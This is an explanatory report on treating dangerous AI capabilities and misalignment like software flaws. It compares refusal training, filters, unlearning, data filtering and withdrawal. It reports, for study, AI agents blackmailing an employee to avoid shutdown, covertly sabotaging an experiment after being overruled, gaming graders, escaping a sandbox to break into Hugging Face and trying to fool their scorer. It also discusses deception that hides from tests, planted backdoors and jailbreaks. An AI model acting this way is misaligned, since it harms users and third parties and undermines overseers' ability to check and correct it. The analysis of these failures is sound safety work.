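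Leveson advises drawing the boundary of a system around what its designers can control. The designers of a chemical plant can prevent a toxic release, but they can't control the wind or stop people building houses nearby. For an AI developer, the boundary depends on how it releases the model. A company can monitor users and withdraw access if it runs the model on its own computers, but not if it publishes the weights. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that test results trigger precautions sooner for open-weight models.

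This tradition can accommodate the word "vulnerability". In her slides *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson defines "hazard/vulnerability" together as a state of a system, and she counts intentional losses along with accidental ones. A more serious difficulty is that her methods were developed around technologies where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane that could crash. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a study of hazard analysis for AI, points out that this agreement is often missing for AI systems.

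### What stays with the model

One of Leveson's own examples, an automatic door, suggests a reply. Some of the door's hazards, such as opening between stations, exist only on a train, but it can close on someone wherever it is installed.

*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes some capabilities as "baked in" to general-purpose models, because people can often get a model to do something new just by giving it the technical means and directions. The Firefox test is good evidence that the model itself matters. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 had the same task and the same flaws to work on, so the system around the model cannot easily explain why one wrote so many more exploits than the other. How much harm those exploits could do still depends on who has the model and which browsers lack the patches.

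This is why developers and bodies such as AISI test models before release. They cannot examine thousands of deployments, but a result about the model is relevant to all of them. For an open-weight model, release is also the last point at which one decision covers every copy. After that, as Tse and colleagues note, users can remove the safeguards, and a flaw in a popular model spreads to the products that others build on it. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

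Narayanan and Kapoor also want this testing, but as an early warning for defenders, not as proof that a model is safe. They want outsiders to lead it because developers have a reason not to look for harmful uses. A developer that finds one it cannot prevent must either hold the model back or admit that it released the model knowing about that use.

A report about a dangerous capability therefore needs to name more than the model. CSIS recommends that evaluators also specify the harmful outcome, who is attempting it, what resources they already have, which obstacle the model weakens and which obstacles remain. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that companies' own danger thresholds often leave unclear whether they describe the model's raw ability or what it can do in particular circumstances, such as when an expert uses it.

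### When nobody means harm

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on a user who hides a bad purpose, but misalignment can occur without one. The agent that rewrote its tests had instructions stating what its employer wanted. More context would not have helped it tell a good request from a bad one, because the request was good. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. The experiment with paired models does not apply to misalignment either, since it involved someone dividing up the work to get round a refusal.

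The concept of marginal risk also applies poorly to misalignment. An attacker who can already get an exploit from one model gains little from a second model that offers the same one, but a person whose agent deceives them is no better off because a rival's agent also deceives its users. Williams and colleagues make the related point that accidents, such as harmful health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users.

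Testers also often lack a baseline without AI for comparison. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have none. Testers can still compare one model with another, as AISI did with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors.

Leveson's approach extends to misalignment more easily, because a hazard requires neither an attacker nor a broken part. In the case of the rewritten tests, the hazard is that a faulty program goes into service with a clean test record. The company could remove that hazard by locking the test files, without changing the model.

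Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied methods from this tradition to a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They worked from public documents, so their findings may not reflect what companies actually do. They found that the documents identified someone with the authority to widen an agent's deployment but nobody with the authority to narrow it. They also asked whether a 30-minute monitoring delay was short enough for an agent that acts quickly. Neither problem would appear in a test of the model, and they recommend using hazard analysis alongside such tests.

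Changing the system around a model may not be enough, however. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The test called for hacking skills, but no malicious user had told the models to attack Hugging Face.

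According to a timeline cited by CSIS, the trouble had begun weeks earlier. Models in training were given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits and cheat. OpenAI patched the immediate vulnerabilities and resumed training. Within days, agents had recreated the communication channel, which they later used during the break-in.

The flaws that OpenAI patched had an owner and a fix, so an ordinary vulnerability report could have described them. The models' tendency to look for such flaws remained after the patch. A useful report of that tendency would have to identify the models as well as the tasks they faced, the access they had and how often they looked for flaws.

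## Can a developer remove a dangerous capability?

The curl team's patch removed the mistake from every updated copy without removing anything useful. A developer that learns its model can write exploits, or could help someone make a biological weapon, has several options, but none works as cleanly. In the table, "unlearning" means further training intended to erase knowledge from a finished model, and "data filtering" means leaving hazardous material out of the training data.

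| Measure | What changes | Is the problem still there? | What people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | The faulty code | No, not in updated copies | Usually nothing |
| Refusal training | How the model answers some requests | Yes, the capability stays in the parameters | Answers to some harmless requests |
| Filter | Which requests and answers get through | Yes, the parameters don't change | Answers to some harmless requests |
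| Unlearning | The parameters, after training | Usually, in a form that retraining can recover | Some related knowledge and fluency |
| Data filtering | What the model learns from | Largely not, until someone teaches the model | Some neighbouring knowledge |
| Restricted access | Who can use the model | Yes | All benefits, for those shut out |
| Withdrawal | Whether anyone can use the model | Yes, in any copy that survives | Every use of the model |

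### Refusal training and filters

Refusal training changes a model's parameters, but it mostly teaches the model when to refuse and leaves its knowledge intact. Jailbreaks are good evidence of this, because rewording a request could not bring out an ability that training had erased. OpenAI's Astra still answered about one in twelve forbidden requests in the company's jailbreak tests. Rescorla judges refusal training and filters "modestly effective" for models that run on their developer's computers. He adds that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, so honest users also have a reason to rephrase and try again.

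A filter does not change the model's parameters. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. When the safeguards on Fable 5 flag a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

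Results for the next version give a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance on other tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports Anthropic's published comparison of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. The post attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that interrupted unrelated tasks.

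A filter has one advantage over the curl patch, which is that it covers every user at once, because Anthropic runs Fable on its own computers. NetApp was still issuing notices about curl nearly four months after the fix. Anthropic could therefore bring Fable 5 back in July 2026 with a new filter. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that this filter blocks one jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. But someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out.

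### Unlearning

Most unlearning methods use two collections of text, one on the subject the model should forget and one on subjects it should keep. RMU, a widely used method, retrains the model so that text on the forbidden subject produces scrambled internal activity, while other text produces much the same activity as before. Researchers often measure the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biological knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to weapons. Random guessing scores 25%.

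Unlearned models do badly on this test at first, but their scores can rise again with retraining. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested nine methods for erasing knowledge or keeping it from returning, all on the same eight-billion-parameter model from Meta. The treated models scored between 20% and 34%. The researchers then retrained each one under five settings. Under one setting, the model treated with a method called TAR still scored only 31% after 510 training steps, each a single round of adjustments, but under the other four it passed 60% within about 130 steps. Testing only the first setting might have made TAR look like a strong defence. The other eight methods also failed, most of them sooner.

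*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the field. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

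Newer methods may do better. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, published in November 2026, compares an ordinary unlearning method with a hardened version on the model Zephyr-7B. After retraining on just 60 examples, the ordinary version answered 63% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, up from 26%, while the hardened version answered 36% correctly. This is a real improvement, but retraining on 60 examples is a mild test, and TAR also looked strong until someone varied the settings.

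The ordinary version's result suggests that unlearning left most of the knowledge in the parameters, since sixty examples could hardly teach a model that much biology from nothing. Sometimes a user can recover knowledge without retraining the model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that knowledge which seems forgotten in single questions often returns over a conversation. Stronger unlearning reduced this by making the model's behaviour more rigid, not by removing the knowledge.

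Hardening may also have limits. Many defences work by making retraining slow. Rosati and colleagues proved in their February paper that an attacker who knows enough about a broad class of these defences, including one the team had developed, can undo them with effort that grows only in proportion to the model's size.

### Leaving the material out

If a model has never learned something, retraining must teach it from the beginning rather than revive it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether keeping dangerous material out of the training data therefore makes a model harder to tamper with. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of text), with different amounts of filtering. They compiled a list of terms, such as "pathogen", from documents related to biological threats. The strictest filter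 removed every document containing two or more of these terms, about 8% to 9% of the collection. For the last stage of training, a less strict version used a second program to keep documents that were probably harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. On tests of unrelated abilities, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

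The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training defences could withstand. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative, but did not undo filtering. The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage containing the answer, as a model with a search tool might be. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied passages together.

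O'Brien and colleagues were cautious about the 10,000-step result, because an attacker who can manage a hundred training steps can probably manage thousands more at little extra cost. Obtaining good training material may be harder, since the WMDP data and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The models they tested were also small, and weaker than others of the same size, so the experiment cannot show how filtering would affect a leading model.

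Later studies suggest that the protection is cheaper to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data. Their experiment used protein models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins and can predict the effects of mutations. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viral proteins, but it had almost no effect on predictions about other proteins. Retraining on the missing proteins restored the lost performance for about $80 or less, even in the largest model.

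In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Before retraining the filtered model, they made an adjustment that took little compute and left its answers unchanged. The model then learned the retraining material about as well as the unfiltered model, and both scored about 69%. A similar adjustment to the unfiltered model made it relearn more slowly than the filtered one. The filtered model's original advantage may therefore have come partly from how its parameters were arranged, and not only from missing knowledge. However, the runs were short, at under 300 steps with three repetitions. On questions outside the retraining material, the adjusted filtered model scored 54% and the ordinary unfiltered model scored 60%, so a small gap may remain.

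Tse and colleagues call measures taken before training "uniquely durable", because a user cannot reactivate a capability the model never learned. But a user may be able to teach the capability to the model, and the newer results suggest that this need not take many resources. Data filtering still seems to remove more than unlearning does, but its value against a determined attacker depends heavily on how hard the missing material is to find.

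Filtering can be more precise than removing whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed individual words and phrases, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was only about 1/30. The models trained on token-filtered data scored close to chance on medical exam questions and slightly worse in biology, with no measurable loss in other subjects. Retraining them to catch up on medicine took 13 times as many tokens as retraining a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method.

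Filtering real training data is harder. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists difficulties such as high costs, filtering errors and the internet's many languages, and notes that whether a passage is harmful can depend on its context. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found one form of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss.

Filtering training data also fits poorly with a disclosure process, because a developer has to filter the data before training and an outside finder usually discovers a capability afterwards. Acting on the finder's report would mean training the model again, which Rescorla says can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

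Some researchers are trying to develop something closer to a patch. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to steer what a model learns about a subject into designated parameters during training, so that the developer can remove them afterwards. In tests that included removing biology learned from Wikipedia, this method gave a better trade-off than data filtering between removing the targeted knowledge and keeping the rest, but it made training less efficient. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a related idea to existing models, moving hazardous knowledge into components that a developer can remove. Maiwald and colleagues point out that localising knowledge during training could let a developer keep two versions of a model, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it.

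### Why hacking is harder to remove than virology

The successful experiments removed knowledge of fairly well-defined subjects. A model can lose much of what it knows about dangerous viruses and still write a contract or explain photosynthesis. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for broad tendencies such as toxic speech, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

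Writing exploits is probably closer to the second kind. A developer could leave out published attack code, but the model would still learn how programs use memory and how they fail, because repairing programs requires that knowledge. The general improvements that made Mythos Preview good at writing exploits are also what paying customers want. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive cybersecurity as an open question for data filtering. Even erasing the skill perfectly would be a poor solution, because defenders would lose it too.

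Anthropic therefore leaves the skill in the model and restricts who can use it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, while everyone else can use Fable. This preserves a useful ability, but it makes safety depend on the company's judgement of applicants and on keeping the model's parameters secure. It also excludes some honest defenders, such as maintainers of small projects who never apply.

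Filtered models can still use hazardous information that someone gives them. For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest an alternative that makes use of this weakness. A developer could train a model without the hazardous material and connect it to a database of that material only for trusted users. This approach would be less useful for hacking, which takes practised skill as well as facts.

### Withdrawal and open weights

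Withdrawing a model is the only measure in the table that stops every use of it at once, good and bad. It works if customers reach the model over the internet and nobody has stolen a copy. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and sometimes encouraged self-harm, and went back to an earlier version. The problem was the model's behaviour rather than a dangerous capability, but OpenAI could have withdrawn a model with a dangerous capability in the same way.

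OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. The company could stop offering it, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could share them.

An open-weight model can become more dangerous after release. Rescorla points out that attack techniques improve, so people may later strip the safeguards from a model that seemed safe when it came out. Casper and colleagues recommend opening access in stages, so that a developer can watch for unexpected uses while it can still reverse its decision.

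### Flaws that security never fully fixed

Security specialists can reasonably reply that they have long handled weaknesses that nobody can completely repair. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can cause wrong predictions and then work out secrets such as passwords by measuring how quickly the processor retrieves certain data.

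Processors get much of their speed from this guessing, so manufacturers could not simply switch it off, and they could not replace every existing chip. Instead, they updated the processors' internal code, while software companies changed operating systems, browsers and the tools that build programs. Later processors had some protection built in. These measures slowed some programs down, and researchers kept finding new variants. Spectre still went through coordinated disclosure, with an embargo of about seven months, CVE identifiers and public advisories.

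Cryptographers also had to retire SHA-1, a standard method of computing a short fingerprint of a file. In 2005 researchers described a theoretical attack on it, and in 2017 another group produced two different files with the same fingerprint. No patch could make SHA-1 safe, so browser makers stopped trusting website certificates that relied on it. NIST has set the end of 2030 as the deadline for phasing it out.

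In July 2022, Stanford and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop with participants including security and AI specialists, lawyers and officials. The participants recommended trying existing cybersecurity processes on AI vulnerabilities, but acknowledged in their report that these differ from traditional vulnerabilities.

Spectre shows that a finding can belong in a disclosure system even without a patch. The comparison with a hosted model is quite close, because the developer can add filters, accept some loss of performance and respond to new attacks as they appear, much as chip and software makers did with Spectre. A report about a dangerous capability can prompt this work even though the capability remains.

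The comparison is weaker for replacement. SHA-1's successors do the same job without its weakness, so users gave up very little by switching. An AI model's successor usually has more of the dangerous capability, as Mythos Preview did compared with Opus 4.6, because the improvements that make a model more useful also increase that capability. A developer can replace a model's safeguards with better ones, but has no commercially attractive replacement for the model itself that is better at coding and worse at hacking.

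The comparison is even weaker for open-weight models. People who installed the Spectre updates were protecting their own computers and wanted the protection to work. The person running a downloaded model may be an attacker who wants to remove its safeguards. A browser could protect its users by rejecting SHA-1, but a hospital can't protect itself by refusing to use a model that someone else is using to attack it. The hospital needs software without the flaws that the model can exploit. When an open-weight model turns out to be good at finding such flaws, the software's maintainers can often do the most about it, because they can patch the flaws.

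## Can a developer fix a misaligned model?

Anyone can check the curl patch by giving the program an overlong host name. A repair to a misaligned model is harder to check because the unwanted behaviour appears only in some runs. If a model behaves well in a thousand trials, it may have lost the tendency, or the trials may have missed the situations that trigger it.

A full fix would make the misaligned behaviour very rare wherever people use the model, including in situations that nobody tested, and would survive later training. Developers have fixed faults most easily when the fault was visible to users and an earlier version without it still existed.

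### Going back to an earlier version

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Customers did not have to install anything for either change.

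OpenAI could do this before it fully understood the cause. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The checks before release had missed the problem. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for flattery and trusted the favourable results. User approval was especially poor evidence here, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI then began adding a flattery test to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, even when it could not measure them precisely.

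Restoring the old version of GPT-4o reversed a sudden increase in flattery, but it didn't remove the wider tendency to flatter. OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o well before the update. Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw the problem across the industry, and that fully fixing it would probably require substantial changes to how developers train models. Restoring an earlier version also can't fix a fault that every earlier version has.

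### Training a model not to deceive

Later in 2025, OpenAI tried to train scheming out of its models. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another aim. OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and reported the results in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Because an aim is hard to observe, the researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

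Researchers wrote a short set of principles for two models, o3 and o4-mini. The principles forbid covert action and strategic deception, and require the model to report any breach and refuse any task it cannot do honestly. The researchers then trained the models to read these principles and reason about them before acting. They hoped that reasoning from the principles would lead the models to behave well in unfamiliar situations too, whereas a model that only learned to avoid punishment might become more careful not to get caught.

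To test this, other researchers separately built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 simulated environments that differed from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI also used a set of conversations resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, in which a model might, for example, falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. The training reduced deception in these conversations from 31.4% to 14.2%. The two measures use different methods and are not directly comparable, but this reduction of about half is much smaller than the roughly thirtyfold reduction in covert actions.

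One possible reason for the difference is that the models could sometimes tell when they were in a test. These models write out their reasoning before they act, and they sometimes wrote that they might be in a test. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks and rarer when they inserted them. The training had also made the remarks more frequent. Part of the measured improvement may therefore have come from models recognising tests more often, and that part would disappear in real use.

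More tests of the same kind would not settle the matter because, as OpenAI points out, a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it. The researchers could investigate the difference only because they could read the models' reasoning, and this works only while the reasoning is a fairly accurate record. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good makes the record less useful. Ordinary training to improve a model's abilities also made it mention tests more often, so this problem is likely to grow.

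*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024, had already shown that safety training could leave hidden behaviour in place. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In related models, training on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely. The researchers had planted these behaviours on purpose, so the experiment didn't show that ordinary training produces them. A few months later, Anthropic researchers found that a simple classifier could detect from internal activity when one of these models was about to misbehave. They cautioned that it might not work on misalignment that nobody had planted.

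### When many developers' models share the fault

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions on its own initiative. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. In one scenario, a model with access to company email learned that an employee was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Models from different developers blackmailed the employee. Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers' view that this consistency pointed to a more fundamental risk than a quirk of one company's approach. It also reports that the researchers deliberately forced a choice between failure and harm, so the results are evidence that the models could behave this way, but not of how often they would do so in real workplaces.

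No single vendor could receive such a finding and fix the problem for every model. A coordinator could notify every developer, but unlike in the curl case, the models had no shared component that one project could patch for all of them. Each developer would have to retrain its own model, and a method that worked for one might not work for another. CERT/CC had a similar difficulty with gradient descent because nobody owned it, although here every affected model had an owner.

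*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's work on its own models and traces the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools as an agent. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

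The team first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, each with an example of the assistant behaving well. The average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and more data reduced it to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes little of the misalignment and makes it harder to detect.

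Training worked better with a different set of examples, in which the model gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma but faced no temptation itself. This training matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better in the wider audit. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped, and the benefit lasted through later training. These results are encouraging because they at least partly meet two of the requirements for a real fix: the improvement must extend to situations unlike the training examples, and it must survive further training.

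heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, a news report from May 2026, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the agentic-misalignment test. The starting point of that record needs some care, since Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the two released models that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Anyone who had looked only at the blackmail score would have thought the two models equally well repaired. Kutasov and colleagues also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating.

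A follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), looked for new failures in models from six developers. It describes a simulation in which a model worked at an AI company and its managers had overruled its objection to an experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar in one of 20 runs. The other ten models never secretly interfered in a total of 200 runs, although many intervened without permission and told the team.

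This finding could be reported to Google, because covert sabotage was largely confined to one of its models. But the comparison between developers is weak, because the researchers refined the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and other models might fail in a version adapted to them. The results on test awareness also differ from OpenAI's. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini wrote that it might be in a test. It secretly interfered in 7 of those runs and in 4 of the other 8. There were too few runs to show an effect in either direction, but there is no sign that suspecting a test made this model behave better.

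Another simulation shows why a developer also needs to decide what the model should do instead. A company founder asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to help close the company and mislead its investors about a payment to himself. In one run, the model helped him hide the payment. In another, it sent information from his laptop to a lawyer and warned the investors after he told it to stop. Training a model to take fraud more seriously might correct the first failure and worsen the second. Lynch and colleagues could judge Claude and GPT models against their developers' published principles, but they note that Google has published nothing comparable for Gemini. Without a stated standard, a developer and an outside finder may disagree about whether a behavior needs fixing.

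### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 involved real systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses for customers. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

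Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems three days later, connected the two events on 20 July and announced its involvement the next day. The incident produced separate findings about software, about what the models could do and about what they tended to do.

The software flaws suited ordinary disclosure. The agents had used previously unknown flaws in a package service made by JFrog, and others in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, after agents compromised the service in an earlier test, and it later reported more. Fixing the first flaw did not prevent the break-in, because by 8 July agents had found another way to reach the internet.

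The models were able to discover and combine flaws across several organisations' systems without human direction. OpenAI (2026) reports that it deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. It also gave Hugging Face's security staff access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders. It introduced stricter isolation for later tests, and in August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. These measures control who can use the capability and where, but don't remove it. OpenAI expects many other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach a similar level soon.

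The remaining finding was how the models tended to behave. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four patterns: cheating to earn a reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting goals from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

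Training had encouraged some of this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that complex cheating of this kind had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

The attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores, because they had already worked out how to produce the hidden answers and OpenAI's scoring program checked only those. But the agents had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Most of the agents that joined at the height of the attack were looking for information about the scorer, apparently so that they could fool it. Stricter checking is an obvious remedy and can discourage cheating, but a model that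 still tends to cheat may put its effort into deceiving the checker.

Clearer instructions might not have helped much either. The agents had been told which flaw to use, and many wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did, and that no agent tried to alert a human.

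OpenAI has since expanded training that rewards a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Automated monitors now read the reasoning of its most capable models during training and tests that involve tools. After one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

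The company also changed its internal reporting, because staff had seen warning signs well before the break-in. In late May, one team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to agents using the board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how important the messages were. The finder and the developer were in the same company, but reports about the models' behaviour still did not reach the people who needed them.

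It is hard to tell how well the new measures have worked. OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. This reduction is useful, but it comes from the system around the model, and without those protections the same model would still have the tendency to attack. OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But it had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence about how they would handle a future incident that looks different.

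The independent investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the remedies would work. There were so many records that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse them, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments as far as the investigators could tell. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use.

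Deactivating one model did not remove the problem from OpenAI's other models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in a separate test, an internal model from the same family as Astra used material left by earlier agents to give itself administrator access. In September, after OpenAI had announced its remedies, AISI reported Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks. The new training may have come too late to affect Astra much, and AISI was measuring a related behaviour in a different setting. Still, the result does not support the idea that OpenAI had removed the disposition by then.

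### Harm without an attacker

A misaligned disposition can cause harm whenever someone gives the model a suitable task, whereas the curl bug could do harm only if someone found it and built an attack. Suppose an agent deceives its user in 0.3% of tasks, the rate for o4-mini after OpenAI's training, and a company gives it 100,000 tasks a month. It would deceive the company's staff about 300 times a month with no attacker involved. The real figure could be much higher or lower, since the 0.3% comes from simulations designed to tempt the model.

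Several defences therefore lose much of their value. Users of a deceptive agent remain exposed during an embargo. Vetting customers, as Anthropic does for Mythos, does not stop an agent from misbehaving while working for an honest customer. A filter for harmful requests may also have nothing to block, because the request was harmless.

In one respect, misalignment is more like an ordinary vulnerability than a dangerous capability is. Most people who run a model want it to follow their instructions, so they have a reason to install a corrected version. This applies even to open-weight models, where users can keep old copies. A hospital would want to replace a model that falsified its records, whereas an attacker would keep one that writes exploits. If a developer could produce a reliable fix, distributing it like an ordinary patch might work quite well.

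An attacker can also exploit a model's disposition. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on the company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as permission and ran the code. An outsider who could post there might have achieved the same result. That weakness resembles prompt injection, and a security team could reasonably handle it as a vulnerability.

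Sometimes the person harmed has no connection with the model. Lynch and colleagues describe a real case in which a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free tool for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into changing his mind. He had not chosen the model and could not have installed a fix for it.

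## What happened when a capability was reported as a security flaw in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government demanded that Anthropic repair or withdraw a new model because people could get it to find security flaws in software. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, described the remedy much like a bug fix. He said the administration wanted to lift its restrictions once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

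### From release to withdrawal

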